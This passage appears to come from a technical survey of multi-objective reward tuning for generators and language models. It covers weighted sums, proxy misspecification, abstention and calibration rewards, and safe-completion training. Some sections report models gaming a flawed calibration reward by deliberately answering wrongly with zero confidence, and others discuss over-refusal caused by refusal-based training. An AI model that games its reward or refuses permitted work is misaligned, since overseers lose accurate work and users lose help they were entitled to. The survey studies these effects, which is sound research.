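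However, the 2022 results do not transfer directly to generators. A network can learn to recognise hats in photographs without getting worse at recognising smiles, and all the training losses can approach their minimum together. In RACO's summarising task they cannot, because most of its pairs require opposite preferences. Overfitting to labelled examples is also a different problem from a reward that pushes a generator towards one easy metric. Kurin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the plain sum may do worse in other settings.

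### Evidence that would decide between them

To show that a specialised method avoids a conflict that plain weighted sums create, researchers would have to normalise each reward, try many weights, and tune the learning rate, KL penalty and stopping point for these sums as carefully as they do for their own method. The method would then have to beat the best results from all of those sums over repeated runs, including on metrics outside the training reward. RACO's comparison over five sets of weights comes closest to this standard. But Chen and colleagues also adjusted the size of RACO's correction for each model family, so the plain weighted loss would need comparable tuning.

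To support the sceptics' case, experiments would have to show that a well-tuned plain sum matches the specialised methods, with equal compute, on generators whose rewards disagree as often as RACO's objectives do. MARBLE's run with fixed equal weights is only a partial test, because it tried one set of weights. Even if a well-tuned sum did match the specialised methods, the tuning procedure could still cause trade-offs, because a developer who chooses poor weights or uses raw scores can worsen a metric unnecessarily when a better sum exists. Whether sums can reach every point on the frontier is a separate question.

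Distinguishing a fault in the procedure from a conflict between the metrics requires a different comparison, one that changes only the suspected cause and keeps the generator, data and training budget the same. GDPO's mathematics runs changed only the normalisation, and a rain-forecasting experiment with GRPO only the reward. If the changed procedure improves both metrics over the starting generator, the earlier loss was avoidable.

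## Third explanation: the metrics are poor stand-ins for the goal

The first two explanations take the metrics as given, but the metrics may leave out something people care about. After tuning, the Korean voice model had fewer transcription errors, but listeners liked it less because nothing in its reward measured intonation. Balancing the error rate against a second score would not have helped if that score didn't measure intonation either. In such cases, the developer needs a different score rather than a better compromise between the existing ones.

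### Attributes that no metric covers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about what happens to the part that a proxy omits. They describe the world by L attributes that people value and assume the following:

- People's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. The cost of a state also rises continuously with every attribute, and only states up to a fixed cost are possible.
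- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy covers fewer than L attributes and rises continuously with each one it covers.
- Optimisation continues until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none.

If the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources to increase a measured attribute would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

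This is harmless if the minimum is tolerable. A second theorem shows that people end up arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes the proxy covers, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the possible states that reach any given level of utility always form a bounded set. Such a bound typically comes from diminishing returns, where another unit of resources adds less utility the more of an attribute people already have.

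Suppose a speech generator has 6 units of capacity, with a units going to clarity and b to natural intonation, so that a + b ≤ 6. Listeners' dissatisfaction is 2^(−a) + 2^(−b), so each extra unit given to an attribute halves that attribute's contribution to dissatisfaction. Developers tune the generator on clarity alone.

| Clarity (the proxy) | Intonation | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.53 |
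| 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 8 | −2 | 4.00 |
| 10 | −4 | 16.00 |

Tuning helps at first, because the original voice was unclear. After the second row, further tuning does harm, although the proxy keeps improving. If intonation cannot fall below zero, listeners end up about twice as dissatisfied as they were at the start. If it can fall below zero, because a voice can be actively unpleasant, their dissatisfaction roughly doubles with each further unit lost. Without diminishing returns, utility would simply be a + b, and each unit of clarity gained would make up for the unit of intonation lost.

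Adding a second metric removes the problem only if the two together cover everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best division gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. Maximising only two raises each to 7.1, and if the others end at zero, the total is only 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes were maximised.

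The theorem describes the end result of unlimited optimisation, but it gives no way to tell how soon the harm begins. Most tuning stops well before that point, and a KL penalty limits it further. A generator inside the frontier can also improve on the measured attributes without getting worse on the unmeasured ones. However, the theorem assumes that the proxy measures its own attributes correctly, so an unreliable score such as CLIP adds a separate problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the result with other work on limiting optimisation as a safeguard against badly specified goals.

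Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, but this requires a way to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The other is to keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever people currently need most. In the first row of the table, another unit of clarity would reduce dissatisfaction by 0.25, while another unit of intonation would reduce it by only 0.016, so clarity is a good proxy, but it no longer is once both reach 3. Revision is guaranteed to help only if the optimiser wastes no resources and people change the proxy often enough. Researchers have revised several scores for language models in this way.

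### Credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found this grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed. It favours guessing over admitting uncertainty, like the reward that trained Shi and colleagues' mathematics models to guess.

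Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost λ. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

which is above zero exactly when

q > λ/(1 + λ)

Each penalty therefore implies a confidence threshold, and a threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The rule has the same form as the one for marking rain cells, with a wrong answer in place of a false alarm.

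Suppose a test has 60 questions that a model gets right 90% of the time and 40 that it gets right 20% of the time. The table compares answering all 100 questions with answering only the 60 easier ones.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 62 | 38 | 62 | 24 | −52 |
| Answer 60, decline 40 | 54 | 6 | 54 | 48 | 36 |

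The ranking reverses once the penalty exceeds 0.25. The model's knowledge has not changed, so the guesser ranks higher on a leaderboard without a penalty only because of the scoring rule.

Someone still has to choose the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which trains models with this kind of reward, suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A penalty of 100 implies that a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but a patient with no other options might reasonably prefer a less certain suggestion. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users, but they consider it impractical to work out, so they propose that each question state its confidence threshold. A single model can then, in principle, be best at every threshold, even if the thresholds are arbitrary. If the threshold is unstated,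 a model that suits one penalty will do worse under another. A later version of their paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls tests that state the penalty "open-rubric" evaluations.

Even with the new score, there is still a choice between answering more questions and making fewer errors. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the size of the reward for abstaining directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that invented answers are not inevitable because a model can abstain. This claim is compatible with the impossibility theorems for language generation, since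 a model that abstains gives up some coverage.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

A penalty that works well in a test can fail as a training reward. Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a hard question, and three are wrong and one is "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0. After normalisation, the wrong answers have an advantage of −0.58 and the abstention has +1.73. A penalty of 9 gives the same advantages. Whenever a group contains only two different rewards, normalisation removes the effect of the penalty's size, which was supposed to set the threshold.

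*KARL* describes a further danger with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in these groups abstaining always gets a positive advantage. The model can then start declining almost every question before it has found the correct answers it could have learned. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

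He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. When they reproduced an earlier method that used GRPO, the model abstained equally often at every threshold. Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the abstention's advantage in the example is 0.75 with a penalty of 1 and 6.75 with a penalty of 9. Very large penalties make training unstable, so RLEC multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b and gradually raises b from 0 to 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the threshold.

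Raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% increased the tuned Qwen3-4B's average abstention rate over eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%, and its average accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, raising low thresholds removed many wrong answers and hardly changed the number of correct ones. Learning to abstain only slightly reduced accuracy when the prompt required an answer. The model then scored 57.4% over all the test questions, compared with 58.2% after ordinary tuning for correctness.

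Accuracy can still fall below the stated threshold, as it did when the model scored 81% at a threshold of 90%. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, it fell short by an average of 38 percentage points. The model had learned to respond to the number in the prompt, but it still badly overestimated its knowledge of rare facts.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Instead of declining, a model can answer and state how likely it is to be right, which leaves the choice of threshold to whoever reads the answer. For this to be useful, its probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added calibration to the usual reward for correctness. Their reward is

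R = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The squared difference is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to judge probability forecasts.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected squared difference is

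p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on c, and the first is zero only when c equals p, so the expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches the true probability. Many plausible alternatives lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between c and y instead of the square, its expected value is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, this is lowest at a stated confidence of 100%, so the rule would teach the model to overstate its confidence.

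A proper scoring rule alone does not reward a model for answering correctly. An answer that is right 70% of the time has an expected Brier penalty of at least 0.21, whereas a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence has no penalty. The correctness term prevents this strategy from being optimal. If the model states its true probability p of being right, its expected total reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises with p. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

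Damani and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose supporting documents were sometimes missing. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. "Other subjects" refers to six benchmarks not used in training.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
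|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Tuned for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Tuned for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model's stated confidence also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, whereas after tuning for correctness alone it did so no better than chance. On unfamiliar subjects, the remaining calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

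The result depends on the weight of the Brier term. With a weight of k, the expected reward for an honest answer is p(1 − k + kp). If k is 2, this is negative for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right, so the model earns a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, creates the same incentive for answers with less than about a 65% chance of being right when it has the same weight as correctness. Its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit, so no finite reward for correctness can remove the incentive completely.

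In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models exploit this. They tuned Qwen2.5-3B on questions like those Damani and colleagues used and measured how its accuracy varied with question difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
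| Correctness plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the weight reduced correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the calculation predicts. Models tuned on rewards with this flaw sometimes gave answers such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user who does not want unlikely guesses might welcome this, since it resembles abstaining below a threshold of 50%. But on one set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, so the model had also stopped attempting problems it could have solved. On another set, doubling the weight had no visible effect.

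Calibration rewards and abstention scoring are closely related. Suppose a model states a confidence of c, and we count it as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above. At threshold t, a correct answer scores 2(1 − t) and a wrong one scores −2t, which is the earlier scoring multiplied by 2(1 − t). Adding up the scores over the thresholds from 0 to c gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Tan and colleagues prove that other weightings of the thresholds also produce rewards that give no incentive to answer wrongly. Using a calibration reward therefore still involves choosing a penalty, because Damani and colleagues' formula fixes one weighting of all the possible penalties. A hospital that cares mostly about high thresholds might want another.

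The two parts of the new reward can also conflict during training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that the gradients for accuracy and calibration oppose each other when a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher for correct answers. Making correct answers more likely then also raises confidence, which is already too high. As in the rain example with opposed gradients, neither metric has to get worse, and Damani and colleagues' model improved greatly on both compared with the untuned one. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that using only a calibration reward based on agreement between a model's samples can leave accuracy stagnant or falling. The paper adds a correctness reward and weights calibration less at the start of training than at the end.

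### Judging the answer instead of the refusal

Tuning a model on whether it refuses or complies can cause over-refusal. That measure also doesn't account for partial answers, which can suit the many requests that are dual-use, meaning that the same information can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. For example, a general answer about how car thieves operate helps owners protect their cars, but detailed instructions could help a thief.

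OpenAI's researchers replaced the refusal decision with a judgement of the answer itself (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). One reward model scores safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation of the company's policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1, and counts both direct help and indirect help such as safer alternatives. The reward is the product

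r = h × s

The policy's test also changed, from whether a request sought advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make harm materially easier to carry out. The model must still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

The following invented scores for one dual-use request show what the product favours.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
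| Overview with a few risky details | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with safer alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A seriously unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low. But the answer with a few risky details scores slightly higher than the fully safe overview. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy, yet under the product, extra helpfulness can make up for a mild violation.

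To test the method, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the version trained to give safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the others. Its safe answers were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests. But a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale and an offer of alternatives gets a higher one, so the scale partly measures the behaviour that the training rewarded.

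Human reviewers were a more independent check because they did not see OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other more helpful in 30%. The new model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. Automatic grading found slightly more violations from the new model on malicious requests about illegal activity, although these were probably less serious. The experiment is good evidence that much of the apparent conflict between safety and helpfulness came from measuring refusals.

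Refusal rates can also mislead when people compare finished models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts and found some that rarely refused dual-use requests outright but often complied only in part. A refusal rate alone could not distinguish these models from ones that answered in full. However, only 32.4% of this group's partial answers came with a safety-related reason, so a partial answer is an uncertain sign of caution. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests more directly whether models adjust the amount and kind of help they give, using benign, dual-use and malicious versions of roughly the same task.

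Unlike some other later work, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal boundary and changes only the content of refusals, so that they explain the problem and offer constructive alternatives. This avoids the risk that partial answers reveal too much, but the boundary is still as hard to place as before.

The new score is also incomplete. It covers only the text of an answer, but an AI agent can delete files or send messages. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that an agent must accomplish the task, stay within the authority the user granted and resist manipulation by others. Measuring whether a model refuses or complies does not show whether it stayed within that authority. The paper also argues that no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe if the input does not state what the user intends and permits. If that is right, a better reward would not be enough,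 and the agent would need that information too.

More information about the user could help with dual-use requests too. A biologist and someone planning an attack can send the same prompt, and a model that cannot tell them apart must give both the same kind of answer. A cautious overview protects the public but may leave out details the biologist needs. Their interests really do conflict, so a more accurate measure of safety or helpfulness would not reconcile them. Letting users choose, as with a confidence threshold, works only when the consequences fall on the users themselves. OpenAI settled the matter through its own policy. Reviewers whom Yuan and colleagues asked to weigh helpfulness against harm preferred the safe-completion models, but these reviewers had not made the requests and were not the people a dangerous answer might have harmed.

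## Is a weighted sum enough?

Most developers with two metrics combine them in a weighted sum. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, object that easy rewards dominate such a sum while harder ones stagnate or fall. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, add that people usually pick the weights by rule of thumb and that the best weights may differ between prompts. Yet a standard argument shows that suitable weights can reach every point on the Pareto frontier of average scores. Much of the dispute is about whether that argument's assumptions hold for real generators.

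### Why suitable weights exist

Suppose an output y has scores r₁(y), r₂(y) and so on, and the developer chooses non-negative weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to one. Tuning with a KL penalty then looks for the output distribution p that maximises

average of [w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + …] − β × KL(p, p_ref)

A weighted sum of rewards is itself a single reward, so the solution from the first section carries over:

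p_w(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(Σ w_k r_k(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this back shows that the target equals β log Z − β × KL(p, p_w) for any p. The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p is p_w, so no other distribution does as well.

If all the weights are positive, no generator can beat p_w on every metric while staying as close to the reference model, because that generator's weighted total would exceed the maximum. So if another method beats a weighted sum on every metric in an experiment, either training failed to maximise the sum or the other method moved farther from the reference model.

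The argument that every efficient point can be reached with some choice of weights depends on mixing generators, as does the proof of the perception-distortion theorem. Choosing between two generators by coin toss gives average scores halfway between theirs, so the averages achievable over all possible output distributions form a convex set, one without dents. At any point on the upper right edge of this set, a straight line can touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives weights for which no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than the point it touches.

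The KL penalty strengthens the result. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) count the penalty as part of each metric. Under their conditions, each choice of weights has exactly one solution, that solution is efficient, and every efficient point is the solution for some choice of weights.

### Balanced averages from extreme outputs

A generator's average scores may be efficient even when nobody wants the individual outputs. Suppose a generator has three equally likely outputs, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two metrics. With equal weights, their totals are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. If β is 0.1, dividing the totals by β and exponentiating gives e⁵, e⁵ and e⁴, or about 148, 148 and 55, so the tuned generator produces them about 42%, 42% and 16% of the time. Its averages are balanced, at 0.48 on each metric, but 84% of its outputs score zero on one of them.

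No choice of weights makes the compromise the most likely output. Its weighted sum is always 0.4, and the better of the other two outputs always has a weighted sum of at least 0.5. Weakening the KL penalty makes the compromise even rarer, at about 0.002% of outputs when β is 0.01.

The weighted sum works as specified, because an even mixture of the two extremes averages 0.5 on both metrics, while the compromise scores 0.4. A developer who wants each output to be balanced needs a reward that measures this, such as the lower of an output's two scores. Each extreme then gets a reward of 0 and the compromise gets 0.4, so the compromise makes up 96% of the outputs. Both averages fall to 0.40, although many users would prefer the result.

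The minimum has to apply to each output separately. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a different target, the lowest of several averages, which is meant to guard against the worst of several possible models of the world. In the example, that target would again favour an even mixture of the extremes, because the lower of the mixture's two averages is 0.5.

### Weights and outcomes

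Evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced results. The table shows how the averages for the same three outputs change as the weight on the first metric rises, with β held at 0.1.

| Weight on the first metric | Average on the first | Average on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the change happens between weights of 0.5 and 0.6, and the last three rows are nearly the same. A weight of 0.55 gives intermediate averages of 0.68 and 0.29, but finding such results takes a finer search. A developer who tried only the weights in the table might conclude that the sum ends up optimizing just one metric.

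Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the results change with the weight. For a generator that makes a single choice, as here, the rate is the variance of r₁ − r₂ across its outputs, divided by β and multiplied by a factor that depends only on the weight and stays between 0.71 and 1. In the example, the variance is 0.84 at equal weights and 0.11 at a weight of 0.7. Results change fastest while the generator still produces a mix of outputs favouring different metrics, and a weaker KL penalty makes the jump more sudden.

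Their method, SURF, corrects the spacing by changing only the weights in the sum. It starts from evenly spaced weights, tunes a model briefly at each one and measures the distances between neighbouring results. It then moves the weights closer together where the gaps are large, continues tuning from the existing models and repeats.

On Deep Sea Treasure, a small test problem in which an agent trades treasure value against travel time, this doubled the hypervolume compared with even weights. Hypervolume is the size of the region of scores, measured from a fixed reference point, that at least one of a method's results matches or beats. The weighted sum could reach better results than the even weights had found.

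The gain was smaller for a language model. Jiang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness to the post. Evenly spaced weights gave a hypervolume of 3.76 and SURF gave 4.03, with the same training budget at each weight. The difference is uncertain because scores varied by more than 0.3 between evaluation batches. The spacing of the results improved more clearly, with the relative variation in the gaps between them falling from 0.65 to 0.30.

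### Flat and dented frontiers

On a flat stretch of the frontier, many results can have the same weighted sum. In the three-output example without a KL penalty, all mixtures of the first two outputs tie when the weights are equal, and one extreme is best under any other weights. No weights make a mixture that averages 0.7 and 0.3 the only best result. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same geometry for sequences of decisions. The achievable averages form a convex shape with flat faces. Each corner is a policy without random choices, and a policy on a face can be a mixture of those at its corners. A KL penalty breaks the ties, but if it is weak, the results are very sensitive to the weights.

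Dents are a more serious problem, because they contain efficient results that no weights select even as a tie. They can arise when the generator cannot produce every distribution. Suppose a limited network could learn to produce any one of the three outputs every time, but no mixture. The compromise would then be efficient, since neither of the other outputs beats it on both metrics, but for any weights, one of the extremes would still have a better weighted sum. Choosing at random between two networks could restore the missing mixtures. A single network may or may not be flexible enough to produce them, and the convexity argument doesn't show whether it is.

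Ratio metrics can also create dents. Published CSI and FAR are usually ratios of summed counts rather than averages of ratios. The earlier map has 100 cells at each of five chances of rain. The middle row below adds a forecast that marks all the 90% cells and half of the 70% cells.

| Cells marked | Hits | False alarms | CSI | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 160 | 40 | 0.516 | 0.200 |
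| 90% and half of the 70% | 125 | 25 | 0.424 | 0.167 |
| 90% only | 90 | 10 | 0.321 | 0.100 |

The middle forecast is efficient, but it does not maximize any weighted sum of CSI and 1 − FAR. With weights of 0.34 and 0.66, the other two forecasts both score 0.70 and the middle one scores 0.69. With any other weights, at least one of the other two still scores higher. Alternating between those two does not help, because their counts average to exactly those of the middle forecast.

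The remedy in this case is to weight the counts. Average hits and false alarms combine linearly when forecasts are mixed, so the convexity argument applies to them. For a single table of counts, every forecast that is efficient in CSI and FAR therefore minimises M + κF for some κ between the two weights that Yu and colleagues derived. For the middle forecast, κ is 2.33, at which marking a cell with a 70% chance of rain leaves M + κF unchanged on average. The dent becomes a flat stretch, and the middle forecast ties with its neighbours for best. Averages over many rain intensities, such as CSI-M, would need more than one κ.

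Other ways of combining scores can select points inside a dent. Tchebycheff scalarisation multiplies each metric's shortfall from an ideal value by a weight, then minimises the largest weighted shortfall. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several objectives, found that weighted sums were ineffective on dented frontiers and that a smoothed version of this rule was the most robust. The rule needs estimated ideal values, which the benchmark updates during training.

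### Averaging separately tuned models

*Rewarded soups* (2023) introduced a way to postpone choosing the weights. The developer tunes one copy of the model on each reward, then averages the copies' parameters in whatever proportions a user wants. Changing the proportions requires no further training.

The closed-form solution suggests why this can work. The logarithm of a copy's output probability is log p_ref + r_k/β, minus a constant. Averaging these logarithms over the copies with weights w_k gives log p_ref + Σ w_k r_k/β, again minus a constant, which is the logarithm of the solution for the weighted sum. In the three-output example, the copy tuned on the first metric produces the first output almost every time, and the copy tuned on the second produces the second. Averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling gives 42%, 42% and 16% again. Averaging parameters would give the same answer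 if log-probabilities changed linearly with the parameters. In a neural network this is only approximately true, and the approximation gets worse as the copies' parameters move apart.

In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2026) keep the copies separate and mix their predictions at every denoising step. This too needs an approximation, because the exact correction for a reward involves the logarithm of an average of exponentials, so the correction for a weighted sum of rewards is not the weighted sum of their corrections. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for aesthetics and for the match with the text. Blending did better than averaging parameters and came close to separate models retrained on each weighted sum. They treat those retrained models as an upper bound, so the plain weighted sum is the benchmark here.

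MapReduce LoRA, by contrast, uses joint training as the baseline it aims to outperform. In each of several rounds, the method trains a separate LoRA adapter (a small set of additional parameters) for each reward, averages the adapters and merges the average into the model. The next round starts from this merged model. Averaging parameters works best when the separately trained copies are close together, and frequent merging keeps them close.

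Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this approach on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three rewards. GenEval checks for the requested objects, PickScore estimates human preference, and OCR checks for the requested text. They compared the approach with two kinds of joint training. The first mixed the three sets of prompts and scored each image only on the reward for its prompt. The second also averaged the GenEval and OCR rewards with PickScore.

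| Tuning | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.60 |
| PickScore alone | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.72 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.81 |
| Joint, one reward per prompt | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.94 |
| Joint, rewards averaged | 0.67 | 21.83 | 0.64 |
| MapReduce LoRA | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.92 |

MapReduce LoRA beat the one-round soup on every reward. Compared with joint training with one reward per prompt, it was slightly behind on objects and text but ahead on preference, so neither dominates the other. Training on averaged rewards barely changed the model. A generator tuned on PickScore alone beat the averaged-reward run on all three rewards, which suggests that the run failed to maximise the sum. Averaging worked much better on another generator, FLUX.1-dev, where it scored 0.88, 22.11 and 0.95, compared with 0.89, 22.95 and 0.96 for MapReduce LoRA.

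Both joint baselines used the same hyperparameters as MapReduce LoRA and about as many training steps. The researchers tried ten different mixtures of prompts for the first baseline, and PickScore rose only a little with any of them. But the shared settings may not be the best ones for each method, and the run with averaged rewards always weighted them equally.

MapReduce LoRA also replaces the reference model after every merge, so the KL penalty never measures the total distance from the original. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the output probabilities by the same exponential factor, and four rounds have the same effect as one round with β a quarter as large. If the joint runs kept the original reference model, the penalty held them closer to it. A joint run with a lower β would show how much of the difference in PickScore comes from this stronger constraint.

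For video, the merged model scored 4.81 for visual quality and 1.81 for motion, better than models tuned on either reward alone (4.37 and 1.66). But the merged model also trained for longer, with about 450 steps per reward over three rounds, compared with about 200 steps for each of the other models. The table also doesn't include a model trained on both rewards jointly. The best evidence for repeated merging is an image experiment with a fixed number of steps, in which merging ten times instead of once improved GenEval by 12%, OCR by 11% and PickScore by 1.6%.

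MapReduce LoRA's stated goal is to maximise the average of the rewards, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that it converges to the maximum under assumptions about the shape of the reward functions. Strictly, the method settles where the gradients measured at the separately tuned copies cancel, which is close to the maximum of the average only if each round is short. The method is therefore another way to optimise a weighted sum, and its results do not show that the sum was the wrong target.

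### One model that takes the weights as input

A developer can also train one model for all weights and let users choose the weights later. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this for preference tuning. Part of the motivation was Amazon's product search, where teams want different balances of relevance and other goals for different kinds of searches. At every training step, the method draws a random set of weights, gives it to the model as an extra input and uses it to minimise the weighted sum of the objectives' DPO losses.

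Adding losses differs from adding rewards. If two objectives disagree about which of two answers is better, the combined loss is lowest when β times the difference between the two log-ratios in DPO's formula equals log(w₁/w₂). How strongly each objective prefers its answer has no effect, because the pairs record only which answer is better.

COS-DPO also lets users change the strength of the KL penalty after training. Multiplying β by c has the same effect as replacing the model's scores with

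(1 − 1/c) × reference scores + (1/c) × tuned scores

where a language model's scores are its log-probabilities. Doubling β in the three-output example changes the shares from 42%, 42% and 16% to about 38%, 38% and 23%.

Ren and colleagues state that the trained model traces the whole frontier if it has enough capacity and the frontier is smooth and convex. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) relies on the same convexity condition for weighted sums in general. In tests on search ranking and language models, COS-DPO covered the frontier better than its baselines, which included separate models trained on weighted sums. Every method got the same number of weight settings, which makes the coverage comparison fair but leaves open whether better-spaced weights would have helped the separate models.

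*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward tuning of image and video generators. For each prompt, the method draws a set of weights, sometimes putting all the weight on one reward, and generates a group of images with those weights as input. It normalises each reward separately within the group, calculates a loss for each reward and takes the weighted sum of the losses. After tuning, a user can move a slider from, say, a photorealistic picture to a sketch.

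ParetoSlider mainly compares its single model with five models tuned separately on fixed weights. All six models had the same starting point and hyperparameters, and each trained for nine epochs. The table gives hypervolumes on 100 prompts, measured with different metrics from the training rewards.

| Method | Photograph or sketch | Following an edit or preserving the source |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.870 | 0.574 |
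| Five models with fixed weights | 0.435 | 0.516 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.827 | 0.459 |

For photographs and sketches, ParetoSlider's hypervolume was twice that of the fixed-weight models, three of which did worse on both metrics than another model in the set. Golan and colleagues describe these models as collapsing towards the dominant reward. This resembles the earlier table of weights and averages, where a small change in weight moved the generator almost all the way to one extreme. The comparison was not equal, because the researchers could choose five ParetoSlider settings that covered the frontier well, while changing the weights of a fixed-weight model requires another training run. An equal comparison would have needed a similar search over the weights of the fixed-weight models.

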